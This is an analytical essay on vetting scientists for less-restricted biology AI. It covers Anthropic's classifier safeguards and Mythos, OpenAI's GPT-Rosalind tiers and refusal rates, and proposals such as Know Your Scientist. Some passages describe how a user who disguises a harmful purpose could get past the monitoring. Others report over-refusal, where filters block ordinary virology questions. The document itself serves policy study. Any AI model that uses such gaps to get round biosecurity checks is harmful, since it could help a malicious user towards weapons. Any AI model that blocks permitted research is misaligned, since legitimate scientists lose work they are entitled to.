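# Letting Universities and Biosafety Committees Vet Researchers for Access to Less-Restricted Scientific AI

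## What a university would be vouching for, and who inside it would decide

AI developers restrict what their public models will do in biology, because a model that helps a scientist design a vaccine could also help someone build a weapon. Some developers also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model, or a setting of a model, with fewer of those restrictions. Vetting is the hard part, because a software company knows little about the biologists who might apply, while universities already hire, enrol, train and supervise many of them. Under delegated vetting, the developer relies on a sponsoring institution, which can be a university, a research institute or a company, to decide which of its people are fit to have access. The institution applies on their behalf and vouches for them. The reliability of its assurance depends on what it knows about them, and in a university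 that knowledge is spread across several offices.

### What the public model holds back

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its public model Fable 5 behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests involving biology the company wants to withhold. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, a capable model that is weaker in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects that still trigger this switch. At launch, the company blocked nearly all biology. Retraining the classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests, mostly benefiting people who asked about lab results, symptoms or textbook biology. The company conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research and drug development.

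It gave two reasons. The first is that, in Anthropic's own assessments, Fable 5 beats experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The second is that the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the chemists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A person with bad intentions can send the same request as a vaccine researcher, and a skilled one will take care to do so. The developer therefore has to know something about the requester, and a university could vouch for them.

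The capability claim rests largely on the company's own testing. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that there was some skepticism when Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found examples of its systems being potentially useful toward biological weapons. Biologists face the restriction whether or not the skeptics are right.

Little has changed for them since August. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* confirmed that queries about life-science research and development would still go to the company's Opus models. As of late October, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists drug design among the topics that can trigger a switch. The checks cover uploaded files and search results too, so an attached paper can trigger a switch even if the question is innocuous. The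 safeguards still intervene on Fable 5.2, the current version as of mid-November.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers a vetted route to less-restricted scientific AI. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply. In this case, "less-restricted scientific AI" means the public model with a different filter, rather than a secret, more capable model. On one general benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The filter makes little difference on average across that benchmark, but a virologist would notice it considerably more.

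### Five questions about one student

Suppose a doctoral student designs altered versions of a virus's surface protein on a computer to find one that would make a better vaccine. She does no laboratory work. A collaborator at another university will make and test the most promising proteins, and they share files, drafts and half-finished ideas. Her work is both virology and molecular design, so Fable routes much of it to the weaker model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block like this does not by itself indicate a violation. But the switch slows her down, and her supervisor asks the university to get her the less restricted version.

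Anyone who vets a researcher has to determine whether she is who she claims to be, is affiliated with the university, has a legitimate purpose, and is competent, and whether her later conduct matches the purpose she stated.

The university can vouch for her identity and affiliation from records it already keeps. The personnel office checks employees' documents, the registrar keeps the student rolls, and the IT department issues the login that ties a person to an account. But she will eventually graduate or leave early, and a developer that checked her affiliation only at enrolment will not know unless somebody tells it. These offices can also say little about the collaborator, whom the university neither employs nor enrols.

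The student's purpose is harder to vouch for. The principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the research group and is responsible for its projects, knows roughly what she is doing from week to week. The grants office has the funded proposal, which may be years old and may cover her project in a sentence. The export-control office, which works out whether sharing a technology with foreign nationals or foreign institutions needs a government licence, may have looked into her collaborator if he is abroad. If she did laboratory work, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) might have a description of the experiments on file. All of this is decent evidence that a legitimate project exists, but weaker evidence that she will use the model only for that project. The PI knows the most but is not a neutral witness, because the PI also wants the work done.

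On competence, the PI is again the best source. The IBC and the biosafety officer, the university's specialist in laboratory safety, also hold some records, though the amount varies. The personnel section of HSU's *Biological Use Authorization Application* (2026), the form a university in Humboldt, California uses for biological work, has fields for a name, a job title, a phone extension and the date of the last safety training. WCG (2025), a company that runs biosafety committees for other institutions, asks for the PI's full CV, no more than three years old, with publications or research experience. A developer could learn something about a PI's scientific skill from a CV, but a training date shows that someone took a course on biosafety or bloodborne pathogens, which has little to do with whether a student would recognize a dangerous protein design if the model produced one.

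The best evidence of how a researcher behaves after getting access is usually held by the developer, not the university, because the developer has the prompts and answers. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps these records for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The university's IT department might see that a student signed in, and the PI sees whatever the student brings to the group meeting. This may change, because Anthropic is introducing a system for business customers, in phases from autumn 2026, that stores the records in the customer's own cloud. Automated checks still run on them, but any human review is by default the customer's job. A university that adopted this system would need someone who could read a virologist's chat logs and tell ordinary vaccine work from something worse. The biosafety officer is the nearest candidate, but biosafety officers were not hired to do this.

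No single office can answer all five questions. The signing official, the person authorized to bind the university to an agreement, would be vouching for facts that other people know, some of which nobody has written down.

### What a biosafety committee reviews

The IBC looks like the obvious body to coordinate this, because it already approves or refuses biology research. Its authority comes from the NIH Guidelines, the US National Institutes of Health rules on research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA spliced together or made chemically. Compliance is a condition of funding (NIH, 2024), and an institution that takes any NIH money for such research must follow the rules in all its research of that type, whoever pays for it. An institution that violates them can lose NIH funds or have to get NIH's approval in advance for every project of the kind. A company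 without NIH money may comply voluntarily, or may have no IBC at all.

A committee needs at least five members who together understand the technology and can judge its risks to health and the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. NIH also requires a biosafety officer if the institution works at either of the two highest of the four containment levels, grows more than 10 litres of culture, or studies gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). Experts in plant or animal containment must be included where the research calls for them. The rules do not require anyone who knows about AI, information security or personnel screening.

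NIH sorts experiments into six groups, and a summary that MTSU (2026), a university in Tennessee, issued in June still uses the same scheme.

| Kind of experiment | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it does not acquire naturally, where this could weaken disease control | The NIH Director and the IBC, beforehand |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC, beforehand |
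| Transferring recombinant material into human participants | The IBC and any other regulators, beforehand |
| Modifying disease-causing agents, many animal experiments, large cultures, certain influenza viruses, gene drives | The IBC, beforehand |
| Lower-risk work outside the other groups | The IBC, which receives notice when the work starts and reviews it afterwards |
| Exempt work | Nobody under the Guidelines |

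The committee's review covers the training and expertise of the people doing the work, and NIH lets an institution delegate to the committee the duty of making sure that the PI has sufficient training. This answers part of the question about competence, but the rest of the review is about materials. For an experiment in the fourth row of the table, the PI files a document giving the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host and the vector that carries the DNA into it, any foreign protein the experiment is meant to produce, and the containment conditions. None of the required items concerns anyone's identity, honesty or reasons.

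NIH gives the committee no means of checking motivation, even though it also writes that safe work "depends on the individual conducting such activities" and that "motivation and good judgment" are essential to it. The omission makes sense because the rules are about biosafety, the prevention of accidental exposure and release. When NIH proposed changes in 2018, one aim was to clarify that the policy focuses on biosafety oversight. Keeping biology out of the hands of people who mean harm is a different job, usually called biosecurity. A committee can therefore correctly approve the containment for an experiment without learning anything about whether the experimenter is trustworthy.

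A purely computational project would not reach the committee. The Guidelines cover constructing and handling molecules, and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain them, so they don't cover a protein design in a file. For NIH's purposes, research begins when someone introduces the nucleic acid into an organism, a cell or a virus. Even if the student ordered the matching DNA and left it in a tube, the DNA would normally be exempt, as long as nobody had modified it to get into cells.

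The first step an IBC could review is her collaborator putting the gene into cells at the other university, and that review would ordinarily fall to his committee, not hers. Even that step might be exempt, because the exempt classes include, with exceptions, work in tissue culture, in the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12 and in baker's yeast, all common ways of producing a single protein. If his committee does review the experiment, it will do so after the AI model has been used.

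A university could have its committee review AI access as well, and nothing in the Guidelines seems to forbid that. But the committee's authority would then come from the university's own policy, without the backing of NIH's rules or penalties. How well this worked would depend largely on how well the committee already handles its current work.

### How much the developer hands over

"Vouching" can describe three different arrangements. In the lightest, the institution supplies evidence and the developer decides. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* works roughly this way. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use, then grants or refuses access itself. For the student, the university would confirm her enrolment, the PI would describe the project, and a stranger at the developer would decide.

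A stronger form lets the institution decide who gets access, and the developer acts on that decision. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a small-scale version, a subscription plan to which a verified PI adds the researchers in the lab. This moves the decision closer to people who know the researchers. But a PI who wants results has a strong reason to approve them, and little reason to be careful if a wrong approval has no consequences for the PI.

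In the strongest form of vouching, the institution decides who gets access and bears consequences if that access is misused. It might lose its own access, pay a penalty, or sign an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from third-party claims. The NIH Guidelines already contain something like this. The biosafety committee decides on most of the experiments it reviews without NIH's approval, and one noncompliant project can put at risk the institution's NIH funds for all its recombinant research, even if NIH didn't fund that project. Losing those funds is a serious threat to a research university, but the penalty wouldn't compensate anyone harmed, and no university could pay for the damage from an engineered outbreak.

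Penalising the institution should make it more careful, but sponsoring fewer people is easier than vetting them well. A tenured professor with a long record would probably be approved, while a second-year student might not be. A collaborator employed elsewhere is a harder case still. The student's university could vouch for the collaborator, although it cannot discipline him and may not know when he changes jobs. His own university could sponsor him if it takes part in the programme and is willing. Or he could have no access of his own and receive the student's designs by email, which would give him much of what the model produced without anyone having vetted him.

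## The proposal to make research institutions the gatekeepers

*Know Your Scientist*, a preprint posted in February 2026 by Feldman, Feldman and Anton, sets out the main proposal for delegated vetting. Two of them are from the Georgia Institute of Technology and one is from Yale Law School. They borrowed the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who its customers are before serving them. They intended it for specialised biological tools that design proteins, such as ESM3 and RFdiffusion, rather than general models like Fable. The mechanism would also work for Anthropic's Mythos, because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a user's access.

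### From the application to the shared blacklist

Under the proposal, the doctoral student who designs altered viral surface proteins would apply to her own university instead of to the developer. The university would confirm her identity and role, judge whether her project is legitimate, and vouch for her. The developer would keep a list of institutions it trusts and give access to the people they approve. The list could include universities, government laboratories, non-profit institutes, hospital research centres and corporate research divisions.

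Each developer would decide what makes an institution trustworthy. Feldman and colleagues suggest considering whether it has an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), whether it does federally funded research that is already under oversight, whether it has followed the rules in the past, and whether the developer already works with it. The requirements would rise with the risk of the model. Access to a small protein language model might require little, while a model that designs whole genomes from scratch might be open only to institutions with proven oversight and a clearly legitimate use.

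Having an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is weak evidence that an institution can vet researchers for access, since an IBC reviews materials and containment rather than anyone's reasons for wanting a model. Requiring one could also exclude institutes that design proteins on computers and have no laboratory. They may never have needed an IBC, although their staff are the people who would use these tools.

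The proposal would have developers refuse some applicants even if a university vouched for them: anyone on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned persons, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations or the Commerce Department's Entity List, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These exclusions are objective and easy to apply, but they only catch people and organizations that the government already knows about. Screening out a malicious graduate student with a clean record would depend on the university's own judgement.

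A university could also sponsor people it neither employs nor enrols, including visiting scholars, collaborators and independent researchers. The student's university would submit the request for her collaborator, vet him and his project, and take responsibility for overseeing him afterwards. If he misused the model, the university's standing with developers would suffer. Feldman and colleagues do not explain how a university would supervise someone who works in another institution's building.

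Once the student has access, the developer screens what the model produces for her. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design looks worrying and her declared project doesn't explain it, the developer can freeze the output, log her activity and have a person investigate. In the paper's example, an influenza vaccine researcher's designs resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the project explains the resemblance and let the work continue. Someone who had claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes would face a more serious review for the same output.

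A lot therefore depends on the declared purpose. The screen might constantly flag the student's designs, since she is redesigning part of a virus, and each time the reviewer would find that vaccine research explains them. The reviewer would find the same if she had lied about making a vaccine. The screen is most useful against people whose cover story doesn't explain their designs, and the university will already have vouched for that story.

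The developer also monitors behaviour over time, looking for repeated flagged designs, unexpected patterns of access and other mismatches between what users said they would do and what they do. If the accumulated signals reach a threshold, a human must review the case before the developer suspends anyone.

The main penalty would be loss of access. A user who misrepresents her work or gets around the safeguards would lose her access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such people, or ignores their misconduct, could lose access for everyone there. Developers would also share a registry of the people and institutions they had cut off, so that a user expelled by one company could not sign up with another.

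The institution-wide penalty would be hard to use. Cutting off a research university because of one laboratory would interrupt the work of many biologists who did nothing wrong, and it would lose the developer a customer. Feldman and colleagues recognize that a developer may hesitate to revoke access because it faces competitive pressure or isn't sure a violation occurred, and they propose the shared registry as the remedy. But a registry would make mistakes more harmful, since a scientist listed in error would lose access everywhere at once. The proposal leaves appeals, review deadlines and the exact criteria for trust to each developer.

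### The case for relying on universities

The best argument for delegation is that nobody can reliably tell from a biological design whether it is dangerous. Searches for similarity to known sequences catch known pathogens but can miss a new design that doesn't resemble them. Software can't yet reliably predict whether a sequence will be toxic or cause disease. A developer that judges content alone therefore has to either block much legitimate work, as Anthropic does with Fable, or let through designs it can't assess. Knowing something about the user gives the developer another basis for the decision.

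Universities already hold much of that knowledge. Feldman and colleagues point out that most designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. Most serious users should therefore have somebody who can vouch for them. The developer would only need to assess institutions, instead of every biologist who applies. The developer could also start immediately by changing its terms of service, without waiting for a new law.

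This has precedent in American government. Federal agencies set the rules and penalties for select agents and export controls, while institutions manage access day to day. For select agents, however, the government also checks each person.

The argument rests entirely on how the scheme is designed. The authors did not test it, and they give no data on how well universities judge their own people. They also assume that a university's knowledge is already in one place, when someone has to collect it from separate offices, which takes time. Yet they reassure researchers that the scheme involves a one-time request and a marginal extra burden. An approval that quick can't use much of the university's local knowledge, and using more of it would make the burden larger than they suggest.

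Feldman and colleagues originally described a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. In the abstract of the journal version, *Know your scientist* (April 2026), they present user checks as a supplement to content inspection. That position is easier to defend, because their scheme still needs the developer to notice suspicious designs.

### When a bank relies on someone else's check

Feldman and colleagues compare the university to a compliance officer, the person who makes sure a bank follows the rules. But a compliance officer works for the bank. The law requires the bank to check its own customers, and outside examiners inspect how well it does so. Under the proposal, the developer adopts the checks voluntarily, the university carries them out on the developer's terms, and no outside examiner inspects either of them.

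A closer comparison is a bank that accepts a customer check carried out by another firm. Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, says countries may let a bank rely on a third party to identify a customer, find out who really owns the money, and establish what the account is for. The bank remains ultimately responsible for those checks.

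The recommendation also requires the bank to get the information from the third party immediately and to be able to get copies of the underlying documents without delay. The bank must satisfy itself that the third party is regulated or supervised for this kind of work. The permission doesn't cover ongoing scrutiny of the customer's transactions, which the bank must keep doing itself.

If a developer followed the banking standard, it would remain responsible for the decision to give the student access, even though her university had vetted her. It would receive the facts about her identity and project, not just an approval, and could ask to see the university's file. An outside body would supervise the university's vetting. *Know Your Scientist* requires none of this, though it does match the banking standard in leaving ongoing monitoring to the developer.

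Feldman and colleagues write that developers reduce their exposure by deferring vetting and attribution to institutions. Elsewhere they say that responsibility is shared, with universities judging researchers while developers judge universities and monitor use. This leaves unclear who is responsible for the harm if a university vouches carelessly. The university might lose access and some of its reputation, and the developer could say that it had relied on a reputable institution. Under Recommendation 17, a bank that relied on a third party in this way would still be responsible.

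Vouching shifts the work of checking researchers to the institution and can give the institution something to lose. It doesn't by itself relieve the developer of responsibility. A contract could divide some of the losses between the two, but the banking standard doesn't let a bank hand over responsibility altogether, so a developer that wanted to do so would be asking for more than a bank gets.

The authors also use banking to argue that researchers would tolerate the checks, since banks verify every customer and payment systems still handle enormous volumes. This is a fair point about inconvenience, but it isn't evidence of how many criminals the banks' checks stop, which matters more for biosecurity.

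### Front institutions, insiders and open models

Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. Because the scheme relies on trust in institutions, a front that got onto the list could vouch for its own staff. They reply that financial investigators have found ways to detect actors who hide behind complicated ownership, and they present the scheme mainly as a deterrent to lone actors.

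A lone actor with a genuine university post is also difficult to catch, because they could do honest research while slowly testing the model's limits or collecting knowledge for a harmful purpose. The authors hope that behaviour monitoring would give some protection, but admit that careful misuse is hard to detect. The institutional check most reliably stops people with no institution, most of whom are presumably harmless.

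Vetting can't control access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the proposal acknowledges that it can work only if developers do not release these tools openly. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organization RAND, said in an interview that her team had tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Vetting the users of a hosted model therefore helps only to the extent that the model can do things the open ones can't.

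Universities would also be guarding access to biological tools while rewarding their own scientists for releasing them openly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees wrote that it had taken years to get such committees to value open-source software. The academic thought most committees would still not give similar credit for a tool released under managed access, and that the lab would have to keep paying to host it.

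For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues offer federal vetting as an option. An existing agency or a dedicated office, perhaps within the Department of Energy or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, would vet individual researchers while developers continued to monitor use. Universities could still make the first assessment, which the government would review. The authors consider this the most rigorous version and probably the hardest to set up, because it would need money, infrastructure and permanent staff. It could help identify front institutions, since a government may know things about an organization that a software company does not. But it would lose the advantage of starting at once.

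They also suggest a less demanding route, in which federal research funders make access controls a condition of their grants. This would give universities an enforceable duty to vet researchers, one of the things banks have that universities lack. The condition would not apply to a company that takes no federal money.

### Proposals that give institutions a smaller role

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, leave the decision about access with the developer or a platform that hosts the tool. They wrote the report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and drew on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. In their scheme, the requirements depend on the tool's risk and on whether the user gets a copy or uses it on the developer's servers.

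| Risk of the tool | Who can get the full model | Who can use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automatic check of an email address or phone number and showing an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If users must also have a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or look at government identification, and then check for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. If they need a specific project, the developer would ask for funding documents or evidence of institutional support,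 or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Institutions supply evidence, but the developer decides who gets access.

The checks for a hosted model are less demanding because the developer can watch how people use it and keep its safeguards in place. Even for a high-risk hosted tool, the suggested checks would not require the university to confirm the student's project. Companies that make DNA to order are often stricter. According to Carter and Butchello, when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The difference is reasonable because a DNA company ships physical material. Biosafety officers therefore already vouch for some orders, but approving an order for a particular piece of DNA is much narrower than approving months of conversation with an AI model.

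*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) starts with the data developers use to train biological models. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data that could teach a model how to make a virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, if the virus belongs to a family likely to cause human pandemics.

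*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same people, pairs the levels with access controls. Level 1 calls for managed access, level 2 for accredited identity, level 3 for approval of the intended use, and level 4 for screening in advance. At the two highest levels, scientists would run their code in a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The paper also recommends that data providers look for unusual behaviour, such as suspicious downloads in the week before someone leaves a job, which few university offices would notice in time.

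Bloomfield and colleagues challenge the idea of leaving decisions to an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). They want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. In their view, IBCs and the boards that review human-subjects research protect academic autonomy but risk giving too much authority to people who aren't objective enough about the research they oversee. They conclude that "end-to-end self-regulation is likely inappropriate" for the biosecurity risks of AI trained on pathogen data. The same concern applies to a university that vouches for a scientist whose grants and publications benefit it.

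They would still give institutions some work. The principal investigator would classify new data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. The committee would apply a written definition to a dataset, which is much easier than deciding whether a colleague is trustworthy. An independent Pathogen Data Board, set up by the government, would write the rules and review the most concerning experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. *Know Your Scientist* would be stronger with similar deadlines and a right of appeal, especially if developers shared their blacklists.

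In August, RAND published a broader strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Guerra, who led the study, had earlier worked on biodefense policy in the White House, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The strategy contains nine measures, by the count in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra divides the strategy into four lines of defence: managing access to information, keeping dangerous materials away from bad actors, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing it quickly enough to deter people from trying.

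Guerra told RAND in an interview that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme, whereas early detection and attribution might. Detection and attribution are a more convincing answer to front institutions than better vetting, because they do not rely on vetting to catch them. She supports managed access for legitimate users and cites human genome data as a precedent, but she did not say there whether a university or a developer should decide who qualifies.

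### Researchers with no institution, or a poor one

Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people who aren't doing cutting-edge biology to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent. They compare it with letting such people handle live pathogens unsupervised. The comparison is less persuasive because, as they note themselves, a design has no effect without laboratory work. Someone with only a computer is further from a weapon than someone holding a live virus, although they could pass a design to someone with a laboratory.

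The authors also distinguish these specialised tools from general-purpose language models, which they accept have legitimate uses for a wide section of the public. The case for excluding unaffiliated people is therefore weaker for a general model such as Mythos. An independent scientist might use it to analyse data or review a paper and have no interest in designing a virus.

Researchers at small or poor institutions may not qualify for access despite their affiliation. A college without an IBC, federal grants or an existing relationship with an AI company would have little evidence to offer under the suggested criteria. A university outside the United States could be in the same position even if it supervises its staff carefully. Developers could choose other criteria, but Feldman and colleagues don't propose any for these cases.

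Carter and Butchello give this problem more attention, warning that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer, poorer and less traditional ones, particularly in the Global South. Under their framework, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of an affiliation can count as evidence. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess the information. Hosted models would also help users who lack powerful computers or the expertise to run a model themselves. Flexible criteria weaken security, since a plausible explanation is easier to fake than a university login. They also take staff time, which smaller developers may not have.

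One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers might withhold their details for fear that their interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Jaspreet Pannu, who helped write the *Science* proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Anonymous access would defeat most of the purpose of vetting, but a developer could verify a scientist's identity without sharing it with her government or funder.

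The companion paper to the *Science* proposal discusses small laboratories only briefly. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover privately funded scientists as well as government grantees, and want Congress to fund a secure computing platform so that small labs can afford to comply. A regional committee could also review data for a researcher whose employer has no committee, though they don't say whether it would accept someone with no employer. RAND's Guerra wants a precise definition of a legitimate user, but did not offer one in the interview.

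These differences would matter to a retired virologist who still publishes. Under the NTI framework, she could show a developer her identification and papers, and the developer could decide for itself whether to give her access. Under *Know Your Scientist*, she would have to find a university willing to risk its standing for someone it does not employ. If every university she asked refused, perhaps only because none had anything to gain, Feldman and colleagues would have developers treat the refusals as a sign that she might be a risk.

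## OpenAI's approval of whole organizations for biology access

OpenAI approves organizations and largely leaves them to choose their own users, so a retired virologist with no university affiliation would also have trouble getting access. It has two main routes. The first, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers OpenAI's mainline models, the general-purpose ones that the public also uses. The second is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, with a lower tier called Discovery and a higher one called Research.

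This is close to the arrangement Feldman and colleagues proposed, in which the developer judges the institution and the institution judges its people. OpenAI's contract for the mainline route goes further by requiring most sponsors to cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of their access leads a third party to bring a claim against OpenAI.

### What approval changes

An extra automated check may delay or block ChatGPT's answers to a biologist who lacks approval. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks doesn't by itself mean they broke its rules. It advises them to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary procedural detail, which can be difficult when planning an experiment.

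In a thread on OpenAI's community forum called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan said the system blocked the answer when they asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates in them. The posts are anonymous and hard to verify, and satisfied users rarely start threads about a filter.

OpenAI's newest Rosalind model, GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, differs from the company's main public model, GPT-6 Astra, mainly in what it refuses. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two models have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI added no training data for GPT-Rosalind-6. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, Astra refused 29.2%, and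 the older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8%. GPT-Rosalind-6 also answered more questions correctly than Astra, 78.3% against 63.3%, but refusals didn't count as correct, so much of that gap may come from Astra declining to answer.

OpenAI says both Rosalind versions still refuse requests for help with biological weapons. It rates both High for biological and chemical risk, one step below the top level, Critical.

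OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trusted access as the model's "primary safeguard". The company trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and chose not to run the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time. If a university approved a malicious student, the model should still refuse an open request for a weapon. But if she disguised her purpose, she would probably get her answer, and OpenAI would have to detect the misuse afterwards.

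OpenAI relies on customers more in the Research tier than in the Discovery tier. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It runs on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model. OpenAI decides which tier an organization qualifies for, and an organization approved for Discovery needs another review to move up. The more sensitive tier has looser monitoring, which is reasonable only if its organizations are better at controlling their own users.

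### From the application to the list of users

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which combines the application form with its legal terms, requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the organization, and authority to apply on its behalf or for the proposed users. Applicants also declare that they are authorized to sign for the organization and have obtained every internal approval it requires. A principal investigator usually can't bind a university to a contract and could easily make a false declaration by filling in the form alone, so the university's signing official has to be involved.

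OpenAI splits this step in two for Rosalind. According to its help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a verified member with authority to represent the organization submits the application. After OpenAI reviews it, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the price and authorizes activation. "Owner" and "administrator" are roles in OpenAI's software, and at a university someone in the IT department may well hold them. The help page doesn't require that person to be the signing official. A careful university would get the signing official's agreement before anyone in IT accepted the terms.

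The route also depends on whether the university has an Enterprise agreement, OpenAI's contract for large organizations. If it does, researchers go through the university's administrator or its OpenAI account team. A lab at a US university without such an agreement can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, in which the PI or another lab lead manages the members. OpenAI also offered, in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, to run a workspace for qualified organizations without an Enterprise account. Approval covers particular workspaces and products, so it doesn't automatically extend to everyone with a university email address.

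Once OpenAI activates access, the university chooses the users. In an Enterprise workspace, someone at the university invites them by email or uploads a list, and the workspace owner then adds them to a group with permission to use Rosalind. OpenAI tells customers to keep the model off by default for everyone else. It also warns that a user whose permission is switched off in one role can still get it through another. A student could therefore get Rosalind through another group without anyone having decided that she should have it.

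According to OpenAI's help page, both the organization and the user need Research approval for the newest model. However, the customer carries out every step the page describes for adding a user, and the page doesn't mention OpenAI checking each scientist. The terms for the mainline models don't explain how to add people, but they mention "proposed users", so OpenAI may see some names when the university applies.

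| Decision | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind for institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Someone with authority to apply for the organization or its proposed users | A verified member with authority to represent the organization |
| Who approves the organization | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also sets the tier |
| Who accepts the terms | The person who signs the form | A verified owner or administrator, after the review |
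| Who picks the users | The customer proposes them and oversees their access | The customer, through its workspace settings |
| Who can withdraw access | OpenAI | OpenAI for the organization, the customer for a single user |

The doctoral student who designs altered viral proteins would thus need OpenAI to approve her university and her university to approve her. Her collaborator at the other university would probably need access through his own university, because OpenAI limits Rosalind to internal work by authorized personnel and forbids customers to share credentials or offer the model to outside users through a product or service.

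Researchers whose employers have no suitable agreement can be unable to get access even with good credentials. In the forum thread, a US PhD student wrote that their department pays for a personal OpenAI account, and that individuals can't apply for trusted access. The student proposed a yearly check of each person's background, transcripts, grants and publications. That would help people whose universities are slow to sign contracts, but OpenAI would have to assess biologists one by one.

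### What OpenAI checks, and where a biosafety committee fits

OpenAI's own checks mostly concern the organization. For Rosalind, OpenAI reviews whether the applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable governance, and the ability to control access. It also verifies non-government applicants as businesses and runs compliance screening to keep out fraudulent applicants and those it can't hold to account. These checks might stop a crude front company. Selected government bodies have a separate pathway for approved work on subjects such as biodefence and public-health preparedness.

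OpenAI also checks the person who submits the application. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for Rosalind while the model was in preview, required the submitter to go through a government ID check. That check covered one person, but the university might give access to hundreds of others. Confirming their identities depends on the university's own records.

OpenAI also checks the student's purpose indirectly. It approves a use case for the customer, which must limit access to people with a legitimate need. Feldman and colleagues wanted a declared project for each user, which would give the developer something more specific to compare with the user's activity. A broad approval is more convenient for the university, but it makes unusual use harder to spot.

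OpenAI has not published a test of individual competence for either route. It describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as a model for "qualified scientists" and expects customers to provide appropriate onboarding. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 customers must have a qualified person review the output before it informs experiments, publications or other important decisions. In a university laboratory, that reviewer would usually be the principal investigator.

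After granting access, OpenAI monitors for misuse using automated classifiers, signals from accounts and organizations, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist review. It looks for signs of weapons work, unauthorized access and use outside the approved purpose. The university must remove users who no longer need the model.

OpenAI's published criteria for the two routes do not include having an IBC or its approval. The closest wording is in the separate Special Access Program, where OpenAI considers "biosafety and security controls". An IBC would be reasonable evidence of such controls, and OpenAI could ask an applicant about one, since it reserves the right to request more documents.

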